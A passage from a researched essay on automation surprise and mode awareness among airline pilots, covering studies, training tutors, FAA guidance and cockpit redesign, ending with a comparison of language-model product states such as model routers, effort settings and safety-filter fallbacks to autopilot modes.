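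- Half of the experienced pilots had difficulty using LNAV to fly outward along a given bearing from a radio beacon, and so did all six new pilots. LNAV flies only towards a point, so the pilot first has to invent one farther out on the line.
- Nine of the experienced pilots knew what happens when the chosen climb rate in vertical-speed mode is too high for the aircraft to sustain, and none of the new pilots did.

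The last result complicates the idea that routine flying reduces a pilot's mental model to the common cases. The switch out of vertical-speed mode is uncommon, yet more of the experienced pilots knew about it. If experience made no difference, all nine pilots who knew the rule would fall in the experienced group by chance only about once in 84 times. But Sarter and Woods picked out these three differences from a larger number of probes, so a chance result is somewhat more likely than that. Experience may also teach pilots about exceptions that have surprised them while letting them forget those that never have.

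Experienced pilots also made fewer slips. Five of the six new pilots entered a new target at least once without engaging a mode to follow it, for a total of nine times. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each.

The two groups also chose modes differently. When given an outward bearing to follow soon after take-off, 93% of the experienced pilots used the simpler mode on the panel, which needs less typing and less time looking down, while five of the six new pilots preferred LNAV. Sarter and Woods's own figures do not support their inference that new pilots tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the circumstances. All six new pilots chose a panel mode for a climb at low altitude, and five of the six did so for the unplanned descent at 29,000 feet. Most of the experienced pilots programmed the computer for that descent, because they judged that they had time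 and would find the targets easier to track.

Experience made no comparable difference on the seven probes that most pilots failed. It also did not reliably protect pilots from one of the most common kinds of surprise. Three of the six new pilots and five of the 14 experienced ones engaged the approach mode without first lowering the altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

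### Looking at the mode display without acting on it

A pilot who knows the rules still has to notice the aircraft's current state. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested this with 12 airline pilots, who flew simulated landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical-speed mode instead, and the aircraft sank rapidly below the intended path. Ten of the 12 did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had deviated significantly. Because the pilots had not made the selection error themselves, the result concerns how well they monitored the aircraft rather than how well they operated the panel.

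Eye tracking can help show where such monitoring fails. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the best-known study of this kind in 2007. According to Mumaw's 2000 description of the design, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera system recorded where they looked. The script included route changes, instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed path and several false labels on the mode display. Afterwards, the researchers tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

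Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe one event in which the researchers put VNAV into an altitude-holding mode during cruise, so that the aircraft would not begin its descent. Only four of the 20 pilots restored the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing. Many pilots were surprised when the descent did not start and could not explain why. In the other events, very few of the pilots who looked at the wrong labels and settings corrected them.

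The nine pilots who looked at the relevant information on the display may not have taken it in, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Eye tracking cannot distinguish between these two cases. Mumaw and Billman, who work on pilot monitoring, point out that a pilot can look at one thing while thinking about another or listening to the radio. A pilot can also notice a change at the edge of vision without looking at it. Eye tracking can therefore give fairly good evidence that a pilot missed a label, but only weak evidence that the pilot understood it.

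They recommend combining eye tracking with what pilots do, say and know. A correct action is the strongest single sign, since it normally requires every earlier step. Their example of a knowledge question is whether the pilot understands that the autothrottle will not manage airspeed in HOLD, which would have applied to Asiana 214.

### A gap in knowledge or a way of making sense of events

Most of these studies compare what a pilot knew or noticed with what the pilot should have known or noticed. Other researchers object that this makes a surprise look like one person's shortcoming. They argue that a crew constantly fits what it sees to what it expects, and overlooks small mismatches until they become too large to ignore. The crew is then surprised and has to revise its understanding of the situation. This process, called sense-making, depends on the displays, the automation and the other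 pilot as much as on one person's memory.

The lost glideslope in the 20-pilot study fits this account well. When the signal failed, the glideslope indication and the steering bars disappeared from a display that the pilots were looking at. Some took several minutes to notice. A disappearing symbol is a poor way to attract attention, particularly when the aircraft keeps descending much as before. Not knowing what follows from a lost signal does not explain the delay.

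In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), De Boer and Dekker tried to test the sense-making account by surveying 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands. They compared it with Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency model, in which people trust automation too much and so stop checking it. They counted a lack of system knowledge as evidence for sense-making, not as a separate explanation, because the sense-making model includes the pilot's understanding of the automation. Their survey therefore cannot show whether gaps in knowledge or the wider process of sense-making causes more surprises.

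De Boer and Dekker's survey offers some evidence on complacency. They expected complacent pilots to lose a good deal of trust in the automation after a surprise, and often to need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem. Of 180 pilots who described a recent surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and 9% reported a large loss. Of the 176 who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves. Both results favour sense-making over complacency as an explanation, although pilots asked to recall a surprise may be more likely to remember one they spotted themselves.

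The pilots' explanations are harder to interpret. They blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker read most of these answers as misunderstandings of equipment that was working normally, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. That is a reasonable general expectation, but they did not check the individual events, and pilots would be likely to remember a real malfunction.

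Their comparison of the other causes is also unreliable, because its two percentages may be shares of different totals. They report a lack of system knowledge at 19% and too much trust at 12%, which seems to favour sense-making again. The 12% is 38 cases out of 315 answers, and pilots could give several answers each. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21%. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of events, since 63% of 315 would be more than 180. If the 19% is too, pilots named excessive trust slightly more often than a lack of knowledge. When pilots rated how often each cause plays a part in surprises generally, the two scored almost the same, at 2.9 and 3.1 on a six-point scale.

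The same survey, reported in De Boer and Hurts's *Automation surprise* (2017), gives one of the few estimates of how common surprises are in ordinary flying, an average of about three per pilot per year. Fewer than 10% led to an undesired aircraft state. Surprises were more common among pilots who had less flying experience, used more complex modes, or were on duty for more than eight hours. Missing knowledge does not easily explain the effect of duty time, because a pilot knows the same rules in the ninth hour as in the first. De Boer and Hurts attribute surprises to the complexity of the system and its interface, not to errors in pilots' thinking.

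Only 5% of the pilots in De Boer and Dekker's survey said a colleague had pointed out the surprise, which is low for a cockpit where one pilot's job is to monitor. One reason may be that both pilots neglect the same instrument at the same time, in which case the monitoring pilot adds little protection. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, analysed eye-tracking data from 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that when the pilot flying looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display, the monitoring pilot did the same.

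The two accounts are compatible, and each explains some of the evidence better than the other. The abandoned take-off is mainly a matter of knowledge, because the pilots faced no confusing displays or time pressure when they answered, and 13 of them did not know how the autothrottle worked. The lost glideslope and the parallel gaze of the 737 crews are mainly matters of sense-making, and knowing more facts about the automation would do little to change them. The missed descent in the 747 study could be either. Sarter and Woods also argued that the two causes reinforce each other, because weak feedback from the displays keeps pilots from correcting their mental models through experience.

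Most of the detailed measurements of pilots' knowledge come from aircraft of the 1980s, so the exact figures should not be applied to today's crews. But Woltjer writes in a recent *Safety Science* article that such problems "seem to persist". His examples include Turkish Airlines flight 1951, Air France flight 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. All four began with false sensor readings, unlike a missed descent in an aircraft that is working normally. The crews had to work out both what the automation was doing and whether the data it relied on were correct.

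## How pilots are taught the way the automation behaves

Airline pilots learn the automation of a new aircraft type in a transition course and then on passenger flights. In 2000, researchers at Boeing blamed this arrangement for gaps in pilots' knowledge like those Sarter and Woods had measured. Mumaw, who presented their work in London, said the courses covered only the basics and airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job.

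### What the courses left out

In Mumaw's terms, the courses taught "how" and neglected "when" and "why". Flight level change, the mode that the pilot of Asiana 214 selected during the approach, shows the difference. "How" means setting a new altitude on the panel and pressing the button. "When" means knowing that the mode suits a prompt descent to an altitude the controller has just assigned, but is a poor choice late in an approach, when the panel may already be set to the altitude for an abandoned landing. "Why" is the rule that explains both cases: the mode always flies the aircraft towards the panel altitude, even if that means climbing. A pilot can work out much of the "when" from this rule, but not from knowing which button to press.

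Mumaw listed several reasons why line flying was a poor way to learn the other two layers. The displays gave pilots too little feedback, nobody in the cockpit had the job of teaching, and pilots had to guess the system's structure from its behavior. The automation was also complex enough to seem inconsistent. A pilot who does not know that VNAV's descents depend on the calculated path could reasonably conclude that VNAV is erratic, and would learn little from using it.

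As a result, Mumaw said, pilots learned a limited set of procedures but no framework for reasoning about situations those procedures didn't cover. Boeing found weaknesses in "how" as well, especially in controlling the vertical path. Pilots also had trouble choosing between modes, managing height and speed together, and recognising traps.

*Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, cites a 1994 workshop paper reporting that many airlines had placarded functions they thought too complex to teach, or trained pilots to use only part of them. Pilots then have fewer rules to learn, but they lose the benefits of whatever was left out.

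### Boeing's "simple but complete" model

Boeing's answer was to give pilots what Mumaw called a "simple but complete" mental model. It was meant to help them reason about what the automation would do and keep learning from their own flights, because they would have a framework for new observations.

The two adjectives can conflict, and Mumaw did not formally define the phrase. Degani and Heymann's test offers one way to reconcile them by letting a model omit any detail that pilots don't need for correct predictions at the level their task requires. Boeing's model also had to include strategy, such as which mode is worth the typing when a controller is likely to change the instruction again.

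Boeing began with one problem, vertical path management, on one family of aircraft, the 757 and 767, with one version of their flight-management software. The planned document had three levels, with pointers from each entry to related entries on the other levels:

| Level | Boeing's example | What an entry explains |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Starting a descent early | The choices that matter, the strategy behind them, the mode labels to expect and the likely traps |
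| Mode | Flight level change | Why the mode exists, how it works, what it suits, what it does not suit and how it can trap a crew |
| Concept | VNAV's descent path | A principle of the design that accounts for several more specific behaviours |

A pilot would normally start at the top, with a task such as responding to a controller who asks for a descent 40 miles before the calculated top of descent. The task entry would list the options and point to flight level change, which starts the descent at once but does not protect altitude restrictions farther along the approach, as Rosenkrans illustrates with a 757 crew's incident report. The entry would also point to the concept of the descent path, which explains why VNAV treats an early descent differently from a late one. From there the pilot could follow pointers to other tasks where the same principle applies.

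The lesson that Mumaw recommended follows the same order:

1. The instructor presents an operational situation, such as the early descent.
2. The pilot studies the task, the modes and the system, now with a reason to understand them.
3. The pilot decides which parts of the automation to use.
4. The pilot sets up the automation, with guidance, on a desktop simulator that shows both the controls and the vertical profile.
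5. Pilot and instructor discuss the result and draw the larger lessons.

This sequence helps with inert knowledge, which pilots can state but do not use when they need it. A pilot who first meets a rule while deciding how to descend is more likely to recall it in the next descent than one who met it in a chapter on system logic. The third step matters for a similar reason, because pilots following an ordinary recipe do not choose the mode themselves.

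Boeing was producing material for airlines to use in their own courses. Mumaw distinguished face validity, meaning the material looks right to people who know the job, from a formal test of whether it improves performance. The formal test was still to come, so the presentation shows what Boeing's specialists believed pilots needed but gives no evidence that teaching it worked.

### The VNAV Tutor

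Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had already built the VNAV Tutor, a computer-based course on the function that pilots most often named as a source of surprises. The course is for pilots moving to aircraft with sophisticated automation. It covers VNAV's modes and how the mode control panel and the flight-management system affect each other while VNAV is active.

The trainee mainly sees the flight from the side. In *Operator Modeling in Commercial Aviation*, their final report to NASA, Govindaraj and Mitchell call this vertical profile display the heart of the tutor. It plots altitude against distance over about 160 nautical miles and marks the waypoints, the top of climb, the cruise altitude and the altitude set on the mode control panel. The trainee can therefore see together the two altitudes that a real crew had to compare across two separate devices. This makes it hard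 to keep thinking of the panel and the computer as unrelated systems, as many pilots did.

In *The VNAV Tutor*, Chappell, Crowther and colleagues (1997) evaluated the tutor with pilots who were making the transition, and report that it improved both the pilots' conceptual understanding of vertical navigation and their practical use of it. The second finding is more valuable because it goes beyond inert knowledge. Govindaraj and Mitchell reach the same conclusion but give no number of pilots, scores or comparison group, so the size of the benefit is unclear from their account. They also report no follow-up of the pilots in line flying. The evaluation supports the claim that pilots can learn VNAV's logic from a computer course. Whether they still understood it after a year of routine flights is a separate question, and an important one if routine flying tends to simplify pilots' models.

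The same research programme also addressed a problem for any automated teacher, that several modes may be acceptable in the same situation. Its Crew Activity Tracking System predicted which mode a pilot would choose and which actions would follow. If the pilot did something else, the program checked whether the action fitted another valid mode before treating it as unexplained. A tutor with this ability could teach pilots when to use each mode without insisting on one right answer. An earlier version interpreted pilots' actions in a Boeing 727 simulator, and two expert pilots who each reviewed 106 actions found nine of its interpretations wrong. The test assessed whether the program could interpret pilots' actions and did not involve teaching.

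### A tutor built on pilots' goals

Sherry and colleagues chose the mode control panel for their tutor and derived the lessons from the autopilot's own software. The autopilot has five outputs: an altitude target with three possible values, a speed target with four, and a vertical-speed target, a way of controlling thrust and a way of controlling pitch with three each. That would give 324 combinations, but the software permits only some of them. The researchers defined each permitted combination as one behaviour, and the tutor names it by its goal, such as climbing to the panel altitude and staying there.

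The trainee learns to recognise from the displays which goal the autopilot is pursuing, and to turn their own goal into the right action on the panel. Neither is straightforward, because on this autopilot the label for vertical-speed mode looks the same whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude or is flying away from it. The pilot has to combine the label with other information on the display.

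The trainee uses a web page that has a panel of working knobs and buttons and a primary flight display. The tutor adds information that the real cockpit lacks. A label beside each control shows the goal it would activate if used now, and the label changes as the aircraft moves. Another label shows the active goal, so that the trainee notices when the autopilot changes it without a command. A marked region on the altitude scale shows where the autopilot would begin to level off.

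That region is difficult to learn from a fixed rule of thumb. The autopilot levels off along a curve with an acceleration of 0.03 *g*, so the height it needs is approximately

*h* = *v*² / (2 × 0.03 *g*)

where *v* is the vertical speed. At 1,100 feet per minute, the capture begins about 170 feet below the selected altitude. At 2,500 feet per minute, it begins about 900 feet below. A pilot who watches the region grow and shrink can acquire a feeling for this without doing the calculation.

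One exercise begins with the aircraft level at 5,000 feet after leaving Portland, and a controller clears it to 6,000. The trainee chooses one of four actions, then predicts which mode label will appear and what the autopilot's new goal will be. The correct action is to dial in 6,000 feet and pull the altitude knob, because dialling alone does not start a climb. The trainee does this, sees the display change as predicted, and climbs at about 1,100 feet per minute to 5,600 feet, where a new situation begins. By the formula above, the capture has not yet started at that height, so turning the vertical-speed wheel would still take the aircraft to 6,000, but the same turn at 5,850 feet would cancel the capture.

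The method comes from cognitive tutors, programs that lead a student through problems step by step and correct each error immediately. They are designed to turn facts a student can state into rules that trigger an action when the situation arises. As the trainee improves, the tutor gradually removes its extra labels until only the information available in a real cockpit remains. Sherry and colleagues also suggested that pilots use the tutor during recurrent training or between flights to restore rules that had weakened because they were seldom needed.

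Lessons based on the software, rather than on what instructors say is important, can cover rare conditions that no instructor has met, provided that the tutor and the aircraft run the same version. But a complete account of the software does not by itself give pilots a usable mental model. Sherry and colleagues found that experts liked to explore the full table of situations, goals and actions that the tutor could display, while novices did not use it.

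Sherry and colleagues report no test of whether the tutor worked. They planned an experiment in which one group of airline pilots would learn from the existing manuals and another from the tutor. Both groups would then have to choose the correct actions and predict the autopilot's behaviour on a simulated flight. This would have been a good measure of the pilots' mental models because it included prediction, but it would not have measured their performance on regular airline flights.

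### Teaching pilots to monitor

A pilot with an accurate mental model of the automation also has to look at the right display in time. Older flight decks had six basic instruments in a standard pattern called the Basic T, and pilots could learn a regular way of scanning them. Glass cockpits put the same information on one screen and added the mode annunciation. Mumaw complained in 2000 that pilots had no clear guidance on how to monitor such a cockpit.

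Boeing tried to make mode changes easier to see by briefly drawing a green box around the new label. Pilots still missed 30 to 40% of the changes, according to 2004 Boeing research that Rosenkrans quotes. These misses limit the most common procedure, in which pilots call out each change, because a callout can alert the other pilot only if one of them has noticed the change.

In a 1998 report, the US airlines' trade association recommended that pilots deliberately scan the annunciation to find out what the automation was doing. Looking only after pressing a button was not enough, because many changes happen without a button press. A 737-700 crew had such a change in 2007. They were turning to an assigned heading when another aircraft's wake shook theirs, and the steering guidance switched out of Heading Select although the crew had selected nothing. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft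 had gone about 70 degrees off course by the time the controller corrected them.

The FAA addresses both kinds of change in its 2022 guidance. It recommends checking the annunciation after every selection on the panel and after any distraction. It also advises pilots to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot is on, so that they have an expectation to compare with the display. The guidance says training should include questions such as "given a certain set of circumstances, what will happen next?"

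Predicting the next mode aloud is a better exercise than reading out its label once it appears. For example, a pilot might say before the aircraft reaches 6,000 feet that altitude capture will come next, followed by altitude hold. If a different label appears, either a setting or the pilot's understanding is wrong, and the pilot finds out before the aircraft strays far. A pilot who only reads out the new label may read it correctly without realizing that it is the wrong one. Predicting aloud also provides some of the feedback that Mumaw found missing in routine airline flying.

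The FAA notes that, in some airlines' experience, calling out every mode change works until the workload rises and crews drop some of the calls. Some of those airlines now have crews brief the changes they expect and call out only the unexpected ones, except in critical phases such as an abandoned landing, when they call out every change. This saves effort at busy times but relies more on the pilots' mental model, because a crew that expects the wrong mode may not call it out when it appears.

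Other airlines use a fixed sequence called "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene". One pilot confirms an entry in the flight-management computer with the other pilot, activates it, watches whether the aircraft responds as intended, and steps in if it does not. In a safety notice to pilots, the FAA shortens the idea to "Select, and then verify" and presents it as a protection against mode confusion.

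Procedures can also distract pilots. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers when the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. The announcement took one pilot's attention away just when new altitudes and radio frequencies were likely, and the airline dropped the requirement.

Pilots cannot learn from any of this exactly where to look and for how long. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), an FAA-funded University of Michigan study, reviewed the research and official guidance on this question. Sarter also held three focus groups with 12 aviation professionals, including airline pilots, instructors and flight-deck designers. She concluded that existing guidance is broad and describes the desired outcome rather than how to reach it. Researchers still do not know what an effective scan looks like for each pilot's role, for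 the crew together or for different phases of flight.

Sarter sees eye tracking as a promising way to fill the gap. In one arrangement she describes, an instructor wears a headset that shows where the trainee is looking during a simulator session. The instructor could then point out that the trainee never looked at the mode label after a change, something the trainee may not remember. Sarter thinks the equipment and the procedures for using it need more work.

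### What current US guidance expects

The FAA's guidance, Advisory Circular 120-123, grew out of years of work on how crews use automation to control the flight path. In 2013, the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint body of authorities, industry and researchers, published 29 findings and 18 recommendations on the subject. The FAA issued the circular in November 2022 and lists it as active. Before publication, an FAA executive described it as a first edition that the agency would expand, according to Aviation Daily's *FAA Plans To Build On Flight Path Management Guidance*. The United States also presented the draft to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for aviation, as an update on American work rather than an international standard.

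Federal rules require airlines to train pilots in the circular's subjects, but airlines don't have to follow the circular itself, which the FAA offers as one acceptable way to meet the requirement. Under the circular, pilots should understand how automated systems work, how to operate and monitor them, and how to respond when they fail or do something unintended. Airlines should also explain which combinations of systems suit which situations, and when to use none. This official guidance, published 22 years after Mumaw's presentation, therefore covers all three of his layers.

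The FAA lists learning objectives for mode awareness. Pilots should be able to interpret each annunciation and describe how the mode affects the aircraft and related systems. They should also know how the autothrottle's modes affect performance and how controlling speed with the nose differs from controlling it with thrust.

The FAA recommends teaching all this through realistic scenarios based on actual events. It also advises airlines against the popular simplification of ranking combinations of automation from low to high "levels" and telling pilots to move up or down. Pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight-management system on or off separately, so most combinations have no natural place in the ranking.

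The most important guidance for pilots with an imperfect mental model of the automation covers what to do when it behaves unexpectedly. The FAA accepts that nobody can train pilots for every malfunction, so it wants them to recognise the effect on the flight path and intervene, whether or not they know the cause. In one example, a pilot has changed the programmed route and expects a level turn to the right, but the aircraft rolls left, adds power and raises its nose. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies the aircraft back by hand before trying to explain what happened. In a less urgent example, VNAV does not hold the intended path, and the pilot changes to a simpler mode such as vertical speed.

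Pilots can also catch errors without knowing the automation's logic. The FAA recommends reasonableness checks, in which a pilot compares the computer's result with a rough estimate made another way. For example, a three-degree descent loses about 320 feet per nautical mile, so descending 30,000 feet takes roughly 94 miles. If the computer puts the top of descent 40 miles from the runway, something is wrong with the data. These checks catch only large errors.

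These objectives describe what a trained pilot should be able to do, but not how many pilots can do it. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the 20-pilot simulator study with crews trained under current guidance.

### Training or redesign

One objection to this kind of training is that it makes pilots compensate for a badly designed machine. Sherry and colleagues' tutor partly supports this objection. Its most helpful feature is a set of labels showing what each control will do, which pilots no longer have when they return to the cockpit. If pilots need these labels to learn the panel, perhaps the panel itself should have them. A better display also helps every pilot on every flight, including those who have forgotten the lesson.

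*Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) tested one such improvement. Glass cockpits already had a moving map that showed the route from above, but pilots had to work out the vertical path from labels and numbers. Vakil's display drew that path from the side and showed the current mode, the modes expected next, where the changes would occur, and their consequences. It could also show in advance that a climb would reach a speed limit and change the mode.

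Airline pilots flew a simplified simulator through seven scenarios based on known mode problems. These included a failed altitude capture, a change in VNAV's behaviour caused by strong winds, and an unexpected climb on approach after the flaps were extended at too high a speed. Vakil measured response times in five scenarios and altitude deviations in the other two. He also rated how well the pilots understood what had happened.

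The display produced statistically significant improvements in some types of scenario, and the pilots' understanding improved overall. It made no measurable difference where another instrument already showed the relevant information explicitly, and it did not make performance worse in any scenario. This suggests the display helped by supplying missing information, not because a side view is inherently better. The experiment supports the claim that poor feedback causes some surprises, but it did not compare a better display with better training. Vakil also chose the scenarios from problems he expected the display to address, so the results probably overstate its benefit across all flying.

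Vakil's display shows almost the same picture as the centrepiece of the VNAV Tutor. The tutor showed it to pilots during training so that they could remember it, while Vakil's display showed it in flight so that they would not need to remember it.

The main reply to the objection is that better designs take years to spread through the fleet, because airliners stay in service for decades. Mumaw illustrated this with a forecast of the world fleet to 2015. He argued that design improvements would affect safety only if manufacturers put them into models already in production, since new designs would remain a small part of the fleet for years. Boeing regarded new interfaces as important but slow to arrive, and wanted better training in the meantime. The regulatory record supports his view that change would be slow. In 2006, the FAA amended its design standard for these systems for the first time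 since 1964. Three years earlier, a US government and industry safety team had recommended that manufacturers apply guidelines against mode confusion to new aircraft types, but only study whether they could apply them to existing ones.

This justifies training as an interim measure, but not leaving the design alone. Training can become a permanent substitute for fixing it if it makes the fault tolerable. The delay also harms pilots, as when investigators blame a crew for missing a mode change that the designers could have made more obvious.

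Redesign has limits, as the unnoticed green boxes show. Boeing made a more ambitious proposal to reduce what pilots have to learn. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, and Rosenkrans describes a Boeing concept with seven, labelled by what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". Pilots would use the same seven from taxiing to landing, so they would no longer have to memorise separate rules for each mode.

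The working group's 2013 report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, recommends that pilots of existing aircraft learn more about how the systems depend on one another, and that manufacturers make the underlying system in new aircraft easier for crews to understand. Some flight decks, including the Boeing 787's, now have vertical situation displays. In aircraft without one, pilots still have to picture the vertical path themselves.

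## Which parts of a language-model product behave like modes

An autopilot mode has a name, a rule for when it starts and usually a label on the display. Parts of a language-model product have some of these features. The company that runs the product designed these parts, so it knows their rules, and each part can change the answer to a question with the same wording. The table lists the main ones in consumer products in autumn 2026.

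| State | What changes it | Does the user command it? | Does the screen show it? | What can a user learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected model | The user's choice, a new default, a usage limit or a flagged request | Partly | The choice, but not always the model that answered | Roughly which model suits which task |
| Reasoning effort | A slider or menu, or an automatic switch in some workplaces | Mostly | The chosen level | That hard problems usually need more |
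| Operator's instructions | An edit by the company running the product | No | Usually not | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| Tools and web search | A setting, or the model's own output during an answer | Partly | Usually | What the product cannot look up with a tool off |
| Memory | Settings, and what earlier chats contained | Partly | The setting, but not everything it adds | How to leave memory out |
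| Shortening of a long chat | The text outgrows what the model can take in at once | No | In some products | That early details may be missing |
| Safety filters | A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags something | No | In some products | The broad topics, but not the exact boundary |

### Settings that users partly control

OpenAI's October 2026 help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with up to five levels that sets reasoning effort (how much intermediate text comes before the answer). The first four levels, from Instant to Extra High, run the same model, GPT-6 Sol, with increasing effort. The fifth, Pro, runs a different model, GPT-6 Astra, so the slider, like the VNAV button, does more than one thing under one name.

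OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in the Chat tab on 7 October but left the models behind the Work tab unchanged, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A user who moves a question from one tab to the other may therefore also be switching models.

OpenAI has tried to make the effort levels feel alike. When it updated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, it said that raising the effort should feel like giving the model more time, "not like you're switching to a different mode". A consistent tone is pleasant, but it removes a clue to which setting is active.

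ChatGPT's temporary chats leave out memory, custom instructions and plugins unless the user asks for them at the start, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026. A user who suspects that memory is affecting an answer can ask the same question in a temporary chat. One comparison proves little, because two answers can differ by chance, but several would be informative. Users can also restrict a project's memory to the chats inside it. That change may take a few hours to take effect, and until then the setting on the screen could differ from what the product is doing.

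Users have much less control over the operator's instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that two models it released in June 2026 had become worse in some ways at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. In the system card, a technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic said it had largely dealt with this by updating the instructions on claude.ai, its own chat site. Another company's product could use the same model without those instructions and respond differently, and users could not tell from the model's name which instructions were in force.

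A long conversation can also change state without a command from the user. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so some products drop or summarise the earliest turns once a chat exceeds the limit. An instruction from the start of the chat may then stop working. Users can't usually tell exactly when this will happen, but they can learn to repeat important instructions in a long chat.

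### The router in GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a program that sent easy requests to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's system card, the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit statement of intent by the user, such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

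A user could learn and apply the part about explicit intent. The rest was harder, because OpenAI gave no thresholds for complexity and kept training the router on new data. The data included when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. The boundary between the two models could therefore move. Cockpit displays also do not show the 20-knot threshold at which VNAV stops following the path, but that threshold stays the same until someone changes the software.

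Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that the router, or "autoswitcher," broke for part of launch day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the next day that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, and that OpenAI was adjusting when the router switched models so that users would get the right one more often. Someone who got a poor answer on launch day could not easily tell whether the model was weak or the router had sent the question to the wrong one.

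The Edge Singapore reported an example from the launch. In one test, GPT-5 said the letter "b" appears three times in "blueberry", then gave the correct answer, two, after the tester told it to "think harder". Without a label naming the model behind each answer, the test doesn't show why the answer changed. The second request may have reached the reasoning model, but the extra words also changed the input, and a second attempt might have succeeded anyway.

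In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised that OpenAI would make it "more transparent" which model was answering. He also promised an easier way to request more reasoning. Within days, AiNews reported, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* gives a good reason for showing users which model is active. A user who sees the fast model handle a complex question well may choose it next time. The label gives people the feedback they need to improve their mental model. Without it, outsiders can't be sure whether the router was new. William Falcon, the head of an AI company, told Fortune (2025) that GPT-4 might also have used one, since OpenAI's models were a black box.

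### Routing sensitive conversations

OpenAI soon used routing for a second purpose. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models as part of its work on signs of mental and emotional distress. OpenAI was testing the system by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post, reproduced in Willison (2025), that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router decided message by message, and the switch was temporary.

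This is close to an uncommanded mode transition in an aircraft, because the user's message triggered the switch but the user had not asked for another model. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented the system as a safeguard for "acute distress", while Turley's description covered many more conversations. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the system off and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

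Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". This is much weaker than a mode annunciation, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask, and the users who most need the information are those who have not noticed one. The reply is also generated text, so it is reliable only if the product gives the model the correct name. Routing could change with every message, so an answer about the current model might not apply to the previous reply.

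### Less automatic switching, more fallbacks

OpenAI later gave many users back the choice between quick answers and more reasoning. While GPT-5.2 was current, the company stopped automatically switching people on its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model, according to a notice quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. In March 2026, it reduced the menu for subscribers to Instant, Thinking and Pro and moved the automatic switch to a "Configure" menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* objected that users of the simpler menu were now choosing a broad style of answer rather than a particular model.

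By October, Instant no longer switched to more reasoning by itself on the Plus and Pro plans. Leviim's *ChatGPT Models Explained*, a software vendor's guide, dates the change to 14 September. According to OpenAI's help page, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the thinking level either. A subscriber who learned in 2025 that those words could call up the reasoning model now had an outdated rule, although the words might still affect the answer in other ways.

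The same page said that ChatGPT could still switch models for safety. About two weeks later, OpenAI had removed that sentence and the two about reasoning, without explanation. Readers of the new version could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the product or only its description.

The documents also differed on which model free users were getting. OpenAI's release notes listed GPT-6 Luna, while both versions of the help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna. Airline pilots sometimes have poor manuals too, as the Asiana investigation found, but a cockpit display shows them the active mode.

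Other model changes depend on usage limits or on an employer. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant mini for users who had reached their limit on the full-sized model. According to Devicebase's *GPT-5.3 Instant mini in ChatGPT* (2026), it did not appear in the model menu because it served only as a fallback. The October help page says that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a user reaches a Thinking limit. The page describes a displayed reset time but no label on answers from the other model.

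OpenAI gives company administrators a setting that sends reasoning requests from automatic mode to a smaller model, Thinking mini. Employees at two companies could therefore choose the same menu option and get answers from different models.

### How Claude discloses a fallback

Anthropic's 2026 products switch models mainly when a safety filter flags a request, and their disclosure is closer to a mode annunciation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the sequence for two of its models:

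1. Classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including memory, files and search results.
2. If they flag certain kinds of content, the product runs the request again on a less capable model.
3. A notice reports the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The menu stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation, unless the user changes it back.

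Which model takes over depends on the topic and the original model. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5, and the Fable models belong to a separate, more powerful line. The entries below combine information from that page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

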